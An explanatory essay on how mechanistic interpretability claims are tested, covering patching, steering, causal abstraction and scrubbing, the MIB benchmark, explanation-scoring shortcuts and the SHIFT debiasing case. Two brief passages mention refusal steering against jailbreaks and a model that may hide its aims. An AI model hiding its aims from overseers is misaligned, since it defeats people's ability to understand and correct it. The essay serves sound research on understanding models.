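# How predictions from mechanistic interpretability are tested in use, and the risk of confirming them after the fact

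## Interventions on layers and the predictions they test

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by what happens inside it. Nobody writes down the steps a network learns to use in training, so researchers try to recover them afterwards. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

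Any explanation recovered this way is a hypothesis. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal. For them, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. The checks are harder to judge than they look because the researcher usually chooses what to check, where in the network to check it, and how to measure the result.

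### Layers and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96. Each layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

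Neither the heads nor the MLP overwrite the vector. They add to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector h after layer 12 is

h(12) = h(11) + attention output of layer 12 + MLP output of layer 12

and since the same holds for h(11) and every layer before it, h(12) equals the original token vector plus everything that layers 1 to 12 have added. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, every layer reads from it and adds to it, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

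"At layer 12" can refer to the residual stream just after layer 12, which contains what all the layers so far have added, or only to what layer 12 itself added. Information in the stream at layer 12 may have been there since layer 5, and it may still be there at layer 25.

### Ablation, patching, steering and editing

An intervention is a change to a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes for a particular input) or its weights (the numbers it learned in training), made to see its effect.

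Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset. The researcher then measures how much worse the model does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both versions are imprecise because a drop in performance doesn't show which information the component carried. To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a model has to register that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and which landmark it names. Ablating a component that carries any of this information may spoil the answer.

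Activation patching can isolate the effect of a single activation. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, illustrates it with three runs of a model. The researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" to get the normal answer. The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Probability is a less steady measure because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

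The direction of the copying also matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different answers. Suppose either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone. Corrupting one changes nothing, because the other still works, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. Real models contain such backup heads, which take over part of the work when a researcher disables the usual ones. If the behaviour instead needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks it and restoring only one does not repair it. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) also point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that a head which moves the logit difference by 0.5 when patched alone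 may not still contribute 0.5 once a head upstream of it has changed, and that single-site patching generally cannot determine whether it does.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model is running. A common way to compute this vector, v, is to take the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average on examples of the unwanted behaviour. The researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and measures whether the model's text changes as intended and what else changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat successful steering as evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but not as an explanation, since adding the vector may affect several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

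Editing changes the weights, so its effect lasts beyond a single run. ROME is a standard method for altering single facts. Researchers use causal tracing, a form of patching, to choose an MLP, then make a rank-one change to its output weights so that a given prompt produces a new answer. They measure whether the new answer appears and whether the edit has damaged unrelated behaviour, as edits made with early methods often did.

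### Four claims about layer 12

A hypothetical model with 32 layers receives a film review followed by "Overall, the reviewer's opinion is" and completes the sentence with "positive" or "negative". The logit of the right word is on average 3.0 higher than that of the wrong word. A research team claims that layer 12 carries the sentiment of the review.

The team could mean that sentiment is readable at layer 12, that layer 12 affects the model's answer, that it is the main place where the model produces the answer, or that changing sentiment there is useful to someone. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

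Readability is the easiest to test. The team trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, on the layer-12 stream for 1,000 labelled reviews. If the claim is right, the probe should classify another 1,000 reviews with accuracy well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These are held-out data, which nobody looks at until all choices about the probe are final. The team also needs a control, a matched comparison that lacks the thing claimed, such as an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that many early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. A held-out score near 50 per cent would count against readability, at least for a probe this simple. A score of 90 per cent on both the real network and the untrained copy would mean that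 sentiment is readable there, but not because of anything the model learned.

None of this shows that the model uses what the probe found. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) summarizes this as "decodability is not use" and gives a good reason to take the distinction seriously. Information from the words of a prompt is encoded most literally early in the network and close to those words, where the model has transformed it least, so a review containing "dreadful" may well be easy to classify at layer 1.

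Testing the claim that layer 12 affects the answer requires an intervention. The team can erase the probe's direction from the stream by subtracting each vector's component along that direction. If the claim is right, the logit difference should fall clearly, say from 3.0 to 1.2, but barely fall when the team erases a random direction instead. Equal falls would count against the claim. No fall is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the model may hold the same information in a second form that the erasure missed. The team can also use patching, but if it replaces the entire stream at every token position after layer 12, the output must match the source run, because the later layers compute only from the stream. The same would happen at layer 3 or layer 30, so the match is no evidence for the claim about layer 12. The patch therefore has to cover one position or one direction.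 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends backing up patching with ablation, held-out families of prompts, and control patches of unrelated states.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss what a positive result justifies in a parallel case, a model's refusal of harmful requests. A successful probe justifies saying that refusal can be decoded from a layer. A successful intervention justifies saying that intervening on that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The intervention does not justify calling the layer the refusal mechanism, or expecting the effect to hold against new ways of tricking the model.

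The claim that layer 12 is the *main* place is a comparison between layers, which researchers call localization, so testing it requires results from the other 31 layers. If the claim is right, erasing sentiment should do the most damage around layer 12, and ablating what layer 12 itself adds should do more damage than ablating what any other layer adds. The team needs the second test because the stream at layer 12 already contains the work of layers 1 to 11. If erasure does equal damage anywhere from layer 8 to layer 20, those layers are probably just carrying sentiment forward. If ablating layer 7's output does 1.5 in damage and ablating layer 12's does 0.2, the model seems to do more of the work at layer 7. Even then, the comparison is uncertain because backup heads make an important component look less important than it is.

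Whether an intervention is useful depends on someone's goal. A downstream task is one whose goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability. For example, a shop may want its automatic summaries of bad reviews to stop sounding kinder than the reviews do. The claim that steering at layer 12 is useful for this task predicts that readers who do not know how the summaries were produced will judge them more accurate. It also predicts that steering will beat a baseline, meaning a simpler or rival method given the same task and resources. An obvious baseline is adding one sentence to the prompt. If that sentence works as well, or if steering makes the summaries clumsy, the result counts against the claim.

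Steering at layer 12 could give the shop the results it wants even if the model mainly computes sentiment at layer 7, because later layers may respond to a push along the sentiment direction regardless of where the model normally computes sentiment. Layer 12 could also be where the model mainly computes sentiment and still be a bad place to steer. Joshi and colleagues cite real examples of similar mismatches, including accurate probes whose directions steer unreliably, and circuits (sets of components said to carry out a behaviour) that pass an ablation test on one set of prompts but are brittle on others.

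### When the layer, measure and task were chosen

The team might have named layer 12 before running any experiments, or it might have tried all 32 layers and reported the best one. The experiment at layer 12 and its result would be the same either way, but the result would support the theory much more strongly if the team had named the layer in advance.

Suppose a layer with no role in sentiment passes the team's test 5 per cent of the time by luck, and a layer with a real role passes 90 per cent of the time. If the team named layer 12 beforehand, a pass is 18 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Now suppose the team tries every layer and reports whichever passes. If no layer has any role, the chance that at least one passes anyway is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81 per cent. If layer 12 does have a role, the chance that some layer passes is about 98 per cent. The ratio has dropped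 from 18 to about 1.2, which is hardly evidence at all. (Neighbouring layers share most of their stream, so in practice 32 tests amount to fewer than 32 independent chances, and the damage is somewhat smaller.)

Researchers have similar freedom in choosing a measure. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, a small older model, with a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rank of the right answer jumps at about layer 15. Its probability jumps at about layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. Someone hoping to find "the layer" for this fact could choose either after seeing the plot and defend the choice. Researchers can select tasks just as easily. Barez and colleagues say one of the field's standing problems is the reporting of results only on carefully chosen examples, or on capabilities where a method does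 well.

Searching all 32 layers is legitimate exploratory work, which produces hypotheses. Confirmatory work tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand, on data that wasn't used to form it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to declare which analyses are exploratory and which are confirmatory, because the usual statistical reading of a result is appropriate only for confirmatory ones. Heimersheim and Nanda use the terms a little differently. In their usage, exploratory patching sweeps through components one at a time, and confirmatory patching checks a whole proposed circuit at once. A circuit check run on the same prompts that suggested the circuit would be confirmatory in their sense but exploratory in the statistical sense.

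The invented team could fix this problem by keeping layer 12, which its search had picked out, setting the measure and the pass mark in advance, and running the test once on reviews it had never used. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, did this with real models, recording its layers, data split and pass marks in a dated document (a preregistration) before computing any held-out result. It gives this reason: "measure enough things and something will look like steering."

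Researchers disagree about which of these safeguards a claim needs before it counts as confirmed. Some think causal tests inside the model are enough, provided the intervention changes the behaviour as predicted and the controls do not. Others want success on an outside task. Sam Marks argues in *downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that solving a problem no one else can solve is evidence that an insight is real, and Barez, Haklay and colleagues would judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. Still others think neither kind of success confirms much unless the researcher fixed the prediction, including its layer, measure and task, before seeing the data.

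## The view that causal tests inside the model are enough

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers without mistakes. It may add column by column and carry the one, as children learn to do, or it may have memorized every sum. Both methods give the same answers, so we can't tell from the answers alone which one the network uses. But changing the carried one while the network is running would have different effects under the two explanations, so an intervention can provide evidence against one of them.

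On this view, to explain a network is to claim that certain parts compute certain things and that later parts use the results. Any such claim implies predictions about interventions that can turn out false. Without such predictions, an explanation can become what Atticus Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), call a "just-so" story, with no connection to the model's internal workings. If the predictions keep holding on new inputs, and matched controls fail, this view treats the explanation as confirmed, whether or not anyone has a use for it. Usefulness depends on what people want, and an intervention can be useful even if the explanation behind it is wrong, as in the example of the shop's review summaries.

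### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction compares a network with a simpler algorithm that is supposed to describe it. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The standard test is the interchange intervention, which is activation patching where the algorithm gives an exact prediction of the result.

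Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, illustrate it with addition. Their hypothesis is that a model computes a carry variable, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise, and that two particular features of the residual stream hold it. The test has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on 17 + 25. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run the algorithm on 30 + 47. The carry is 0.
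3. Run the algorithm on 17 + 25 again, but set the carry to 0. The tens column now gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones column still gives 2, so the answer is 32.
4. Do the same to the network. Save the two features from its run on 30 + 47, insert them into its run on 17 + 25, and read the answer.

The hypothesis passes the test if the network outputs 32. This is a demanding prediction because 32 is not the right answer to either problem. A patch that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce it, and a patch that carried over the whole other problem would produce 77.

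Researchers repeat this on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched network and the patched algorithm agree. They rarely expect 100 per cent with large networks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the realistic aim as approximate abstraction, with this accuracy measuring how closely the two match.

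The features are usually not single neurons, so researchers have to search for them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a rotation of the activation space so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates reproduces the algorithm's answers. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs they did not use to learn the rotation.

Mueller and colleagues tested the carry hypothesis on real models and found little support for it. Gemma 2 2B performed at chance, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 66 per cent at its best layer, which they consider only a faint sign of success. So the test can reject a plausible explanation, but it doesn't show why the explanation failed. The models may not carry the one at all, or they may store the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes more generally that researchers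 who test the wrong alignments may miss real causal structure.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation also implies that many changes should make no difference. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022, describes a way to test all these implications together.

Suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D combines the two checks into "at least one is", and part C and the third number don't matter. A's check is true for both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is right, a researcher can replace A's activation on the first input with its activation on the second, and the network should do as well as before. The researcher can likewise replace D's activation with one from any input that gives D the same result, and C's with one from any input.

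Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits. It works backwards from the output and picks each replacement at random from the permitted inputs. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains. Redwood Research prefers to replace an activation with a real one from another input, rather than with zero or an average, because this keeps the activation's usual range of values and removes only its connection to the current input.

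The team tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The team's broadest claim, that three attention heads pass the important information to the output, recovered 93 per cent of performance. Adding a claim about what those heads read lowered the score to 88 or 84 per cent, depending on the claim, and combining all the claims lowered it to 72 per cent. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more ways to fail. The empty hypothesis that everything in the network matters would permit no swaps and score 100 per cent, so a score means little unless one knows how specific the hypothesis is.

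The second trial concerned induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern: if B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B the next time A appears. In a two-layer model, a simple account of how these heads work recovered only 35 per cent. The team then revised the account so that the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added several other pathways, which raised the score to 86 per cent. The revised account is a much better explanation and fits the results, but because the team revised it in response to the score, only a run on fresh text could show whether it predicts new results.

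The method can also pass a wrong explanation. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, it can't distinguish a component that detects one from a component that detects the other. It can also pass an incomplete explanation. Some models follow a rule of thumb and have other components that suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, those components only hurt performance, so an explanation that leaves them out looks better than it should.

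Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that it was still the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but that it had mainly produced negative results. In Shlegeris's view, researchers had little reason to adopt it because it correctly shows that their explanations are bad. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method. Shlegeris now thinks faithful explanations of large models are out of reach and would judge work on model internals by practical tasks. This pessimism about meeting the causal standard doesn't show that an explanation which met it would still be unconfirmed.

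### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Both of these methods judge an explanation mainly by the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues object in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) that the intermediate steps could then be wrong without anyone noticing. They propose axioms for checking those steps directly.

They divide the network into consecutive components and the explanation into the same number of steps. They also require two translations: α turns an activation into a symbol used in the explanation, such as "carry = 1", and γ turns a symbol back into an activation. An explanation is then valid, up to an error rate ε, if it satisfies four axioms:

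- **Component equivalence:** given the network's real state before a component, translated by α, the matching step produces the same symbol as the network's real state afterwards.
- **Prefix equivalence:** the same holds when the explanation runs from the beginning and relies on its own earlier results.
- **Component replaceability:** substituting one step for the matching component leaves the network's final answer unchanged.
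- **Prefix replaceability:** substituting the whole explanation up to that point also leaves the answer unchanged.

Each axiom must hold on at least a 1 − ε share of inputs. Prefix equivalence, for example, requires

Pr[α(network's state after component i) = explanation's state after step i] ≥ 1 − ε

for every i. The prefix axioms are needed because errors build up. If an explanation has ten steps and each is right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors that never cancel, the whole chain is right only about 60 per cent of the time.

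Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether the ten two-part conditions in a logical formula, which has up to five true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. According to their explanation, the first block reads the conditions, 34 neurons in the second block test different assignments of true and false, and the last stage answers yes if any of these neurons is active. They described the neurons in two ways, and the simpler description got the neurons' states wrong on about 31 per cent of formulas, against 18 per cent for the more complicated one. Yet substituting the simpler description into the network changed only 0.3 per cent of its answers, against 1.3 per cent for the complicated one, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would have preferred the description that was less accurate about the neurons.

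The axioms still leave the researcher with choices that affect the error rate. These low figures depend on a γ that sets active neurons to an especially high value, and without this boost the substitutions changed 13.5 and 25 per cent of answers. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a well-known explanation of a network that uses trigonometry to do addition modulo 113. The explanation matched the network perfectly when they counted two intermediate states as equal if they had the same later effects. When they rounded the numbers to one decimal place instead, the second component failed on every input. The error rate can therefore be interpreted only once the researcher has decided what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues consider their four axioms necessary but possibly not sufficient, and they left two more informal ones for future work.

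### A benchmark for causal claims

If causal tests are the right standard, researchers should be able to use them to compare methods. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) for this purpose. Its two tracks cover methods that find circuits and methods that find where a model holds a particular variable, such as the carry in addition.

The four tasks are completing a sentence with the right person's name, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The team chose the first two because researchers had studied them heavily. It included the last two, which researchers had studied less, so that methods can't succeed merely by suiting familiar examples. The five models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 Small, and a network the team trained to contain a known circuit. Each task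 has training data for discovery, validation data for tuning, a public test set, and a private test set that entrants never see. For the name task, the private set contains names and objects absent from the public data.

The circuit track starts from faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a contrasting prompt. To compute m(circuit), the researcher patches every component outside the circuit with its activation from the contrasting prompt. To compute m(nothing), the researcher patches every component in the model. A circuit with f = 1 produces the same logit difference as the whole model. Because researchers could otherwise pick a circuit size that scores well, MIB measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. It reports the area under the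 curve of f against size, which is larger for circuits that help performance, and the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the whole model.

Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients did best overall. On the name task in Llama 3.1, the best circuits' distance from the model rounded to 0.00, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. On the harder science questions, the distance was 0.22 for the method with the best overall record and again 0.74 for random circuits. In the network with the known circuit, the best method scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect recovery and 0.5 is guessing, but patching the connections one at a time unexpectedly scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of changing many together.

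DAS did best in the variable track, which is unsurprising because it was the only method that learned its features from the algorithm it was scored against. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than ordinary neurons. An SAE is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features, which researchers had hoped would match the model's own concepts. For the position of the right answer in Gemma's multiple-choice questions, DAS averaged 79 per cent across layers, neurons 56 per cent and SAE features 48 per cent. At their best layers, the figures were 96, 76 and 57 per cent. The track discards every example that the model answers wrongly, so it tests only explanations of the model's correct answers.

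### The case for full reverse-engineering

MIB ranks methods without reference to any practical goal. Some researchers have come to see this as a weakness and want to judge interpretability by progress on tasks that matter for safety. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, responded to this pragmatic approach in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, which defends the goal of fully understanding networks.

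Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values. Each value gives a little information, but together they may be misleading. A debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. The difference matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may be hiding its aims. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

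Gao argues that causal tests can show researchers whether they are getting closer to such an ambitious goal, which answers the usual complaint that nobody can tell. In one test, researchers replace a feature's activations with those that a written explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs as well. In another, they apply causal scrubbing, or a better method, to whole circuits. Gao admits that current methods get "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now and gradually make them stricter.

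As evidence of progress, Gao notes that a 2022 circuit for the name task needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao's team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the team trained new networks to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model.

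One critic replied to *An ambitious vision for interpretability* that full understanding is impossible, because networks absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. A researcher would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network even to answer one question with certainty. The critic had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but backup heads and heads that work against the main circuit had made even these hard to find. Another reply proposed understanding one-layer models completely before moving to two layers and then four.

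A separate essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that understanding a model and improving a metric should be judged separately. Studying internals takes a lot of resources. If researchers must also beat methods that ignore internals, the essay warns, only work that improves the metric will survive, even if it explains nothing. This argument supports keeping a causal standard for explanations, but it doesn't show that existing causal tests are strict enough, and there is good evidence that some are not.

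### When the test fits a random network

An interchange intervention needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. DAS uses a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof's other main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any required output, each layer has some activation that can produce it.

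If an activation still contains the whole input, a powerful enough map can recover the input, run the algorithm, and write back an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network may not use the algorithm at all.

The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that can't do the task. In a small untrained network, flexible maps reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy on a task about whether pairs of items match. On the name task, they reached 100 per cent in language models with random weights. These scores came from held-out examples, so holding out data did not by itself expose the problem. With linear maps, the small network's third layer matched the algorithm much less well than its earlier layers, but with flexible maps this difference between layers disappeared.

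One reply is to allow only linear maps. In a 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only by the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the name task, which is how a good test should behave. But the restriction is justified only if networks store the relevant information linearly, and researchers have found concepts that networks seem to store in other ways. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear reading in this case but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task.

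Held-out data offer better protection when they differ more from the training data. When the training and test sets had no names in common, the flexible map's accuracy on the name task collapsed. The map had learned something about particular names, but a real mechanism for the task should work for any name. MIB's private test set applies this check to the name task, which matters because the benchmark accepts non-linear maps. An untrained copy of the network is another useful control, as it is for probes. Without these safeguards, even perfect interchange accuracy may reflect only the map. It is strong evidence when the map is simple, the untrained copy fails and the test inputs differ from the training data in this stronger way.

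### Explanations that predict when a neuron fires

Many claims about what is inside a model rest on a weaker kind of prediction, one tested without intervening on the model. A researcher, or another AI model, looks at texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes an explanation, such as "fires on references to boats". A scorer then uses the explanation to predict where the neuron will fire in other texts.

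*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes an unusually optimistic claim that rests partly on such predictions. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model. If the new figure is right, researchers may be able to study neurons directly instead of relying on SAEs. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

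The scores behind claims of this kind can be misleading. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a common test called fuzzing, in which a language model is given an explanation and a passage with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the explanation. For 500 features of GPT-2 Small, the language models were right 83.8 per cent of the time, averaged over real and false examples. A rule that only counted the marks, without using the explanation, was right 96.9 per cent of the time, because the false examples had 3.6 marks on average and the real ones had 1.9.

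The counting rule relied on knowing how many marks the false examples carried, which Chen supplied. Chen therefore looked for a rule that didn't need this information and found one that scored 90.5 per cent. Chen then tested that rule, without changing it further, on 500 new features in a preregistered experiment. It scored 90.2 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for the language models. The result on a small set of features from Gemma was inconclusive.

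The explanations still carry some information. On text without the cues, a scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the features' real activations when it was given the right explanations, and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. Chen also did not find that the language models were using the shortcut, or that published rankings of explanations were wrong. But the level of a score can mislead, because 84 per cent is not good evidence for an explanation when a rule that ignores the explanation gets 97 per cent. Chen recommends reporting the result of the best such rule next to every score.

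Rewording the input can also change which explanations seem to apply. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared an SAE's 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. In GPT-2, this replacement could cut the overlap between the two sets to 0.37, averaged across layers, where 1 means the sets are identical. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21 per cent of such replacements.

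Chen's data came from SAE features and from neurons in GPT-2 XL, so they don't refute Cammarata's claim about Qwen. A comparison with shuffled explanations and with rules that don't use explanations would show how much of the neurons' firing the explanations predict. But even a perfect prediction of firing wouldn't show how the neuron affects the rest of the network. Gao's proposal would test that too, because the model would run on activations predicted from the explanation instead of the real ones.

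## The view that success on an outside task is the test

A test inside the model can give a high score for reasons unrelated to the explanation, as the fuzzing scores and the flexible maps show. Researchers can add controls, but they usually work out which control a new kind of claim needs only after people have started making it. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, proposes using downstream tasks to avoid this delay.

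### Illusory and unimportant insights

Marks worries that an insight from interpretability research may be illusory, or may be true but unimportant. Saliency maps, an example of the first problem, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, but they look just as convincing when the network's weights are random. As an example of the second, Marks imagines someone discovering that a numerical quirk makes GPT-2's vector for the words "tough luck" 1.00001 times as long as it should be.

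Even a long list of real insights may not show how close a field is to its goal. Some neuroscientists have long hoped for a truth serum, but as far as Marks knows, nothing inspired by neuroscience works better than alcohol. It's hard to tell from the insights alone whether a better serum needs a few more of them or hundreds. Beating the existing method, even on a toy problem, would suggest that the goal is within reach. Stephen Casper made the related argument on the podcast AXRP (2023) that engineering applications give researchers a signal of whether the field is making progress.

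Marks's test is whether interpretability beats other methods on a downstream task, such as making a model more honest. A researcher who tries this using the model's activations and some data about honesty should compare the result with telling the model to be honest, putting the data in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on the data. Marks wants the comparison to include the best alternative, even if the researcher hasn't heard of it.

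One commenter objected that information theory proved useful far outside its original field, and that its elegance was the best early sign of this. A reply pointed out that plenty of elegant mathematics has no applications. If a framework still has no applications after a reasonable time, its elegance is a weak reason to expect one.

### Fair fights and harder contests

Marks calls a comparison a fair fight if the rival methods have the same resources and restrictions. In a no-holds-barred contest, the rivals may do anything that solves the problem, including collecting new data that removes it. An in-the-wild demonstration tackles a problem that people face in practice.

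Marks asks only for fair fights, which can be quite artificial. An illusory insight should fail in a fair fight too, so Marks thinks fair fights provide most of the evidence that an insight is real. The harder contests also depend on whether a particular problem is likely to arise naturally, which Marks thinks we can partly answer by reasoning about what future AI systems will be like.

In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that if researchers can see a problem in a model's outputs, ordinary training will probably fix it at least as well as interpretability would. Interpretability has better prospects when something prevents ordinary training from fixing the problem. For example, if all the X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a classifier trained on them may learn to recognize the hospital instead of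 the disease. Getting better data could mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

Marks concedes that this is an odd way to choose problems, since it means starting from the tools and looking for problems that suit them. The tool can still lose to other methods on a task chosen this way, so the result isn't decided in advance. But a win is only weak evidence of how the tool would do on other tasks.

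### SHIFT and the gendered words

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks and colleagues, contains such a task, which is to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. In the labelled training data, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can get every answer right by learning gender. The team had to produce a classifier that also works on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, without using any labelled examples from that set.

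Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still removed.

The team trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit they found had 67 features, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promoted words associated with women. The results on the balanced set, in per cent, were:

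| Method | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

A classifier that ignores gender should give answers that match gender about 50 per cent of the time. The last column gives profession accuracy for the one of the four groups on which the classifier does worst. The concept bottleneck was the only rival method Marks could think of that worked under the same restrictions. It classifies a biography using only how closely the model's representation of that biography resembles various concepts.

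The team also tried SHIFT with ordinary neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to ablate, accuracy reached only 75.5 per cent. These results looked like good evidence that SAE features capture something real about how the model represents gender.

Tim Hua then found a much simpler method, described in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*. Hua deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a classifier on what remained. With activations from layer 1, it reached 93.7 per cent on the balanced set and 89.2 per cent on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With activations from layer 4, which the original experiment had used, it reached only 86.5 per cent, so SHIFT with retraining still did better at that layer. But someone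 who only wanted a good classifier could delete the words, use layer 1 and do without SAEs.

Hua also examined which of the 55 features accounted for SHIFT's success. Ten came from the start of the model, where the activations represent little more than individual tokens. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6 per cent accuracy overall and 72.3 per cent on the worst group, compared with 84 and 58.5 per cent when only the other 45 were ablated. So most of the success could come from features that detect words like "she", although the later features had some effect by themselves.

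Marks accepted the criticism and notes that SHIFT, like word deletion, might not work on other tasks. Marks will worry that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where deleting words fails and SHIFT succeeds. This seems right, because SHIFT's success was good evidence for SAEs only as long as it seemed unlikely without a real grasp of the model's concept of gender. Once deleting a list of words worked too, the same scores were much weaker evidence.

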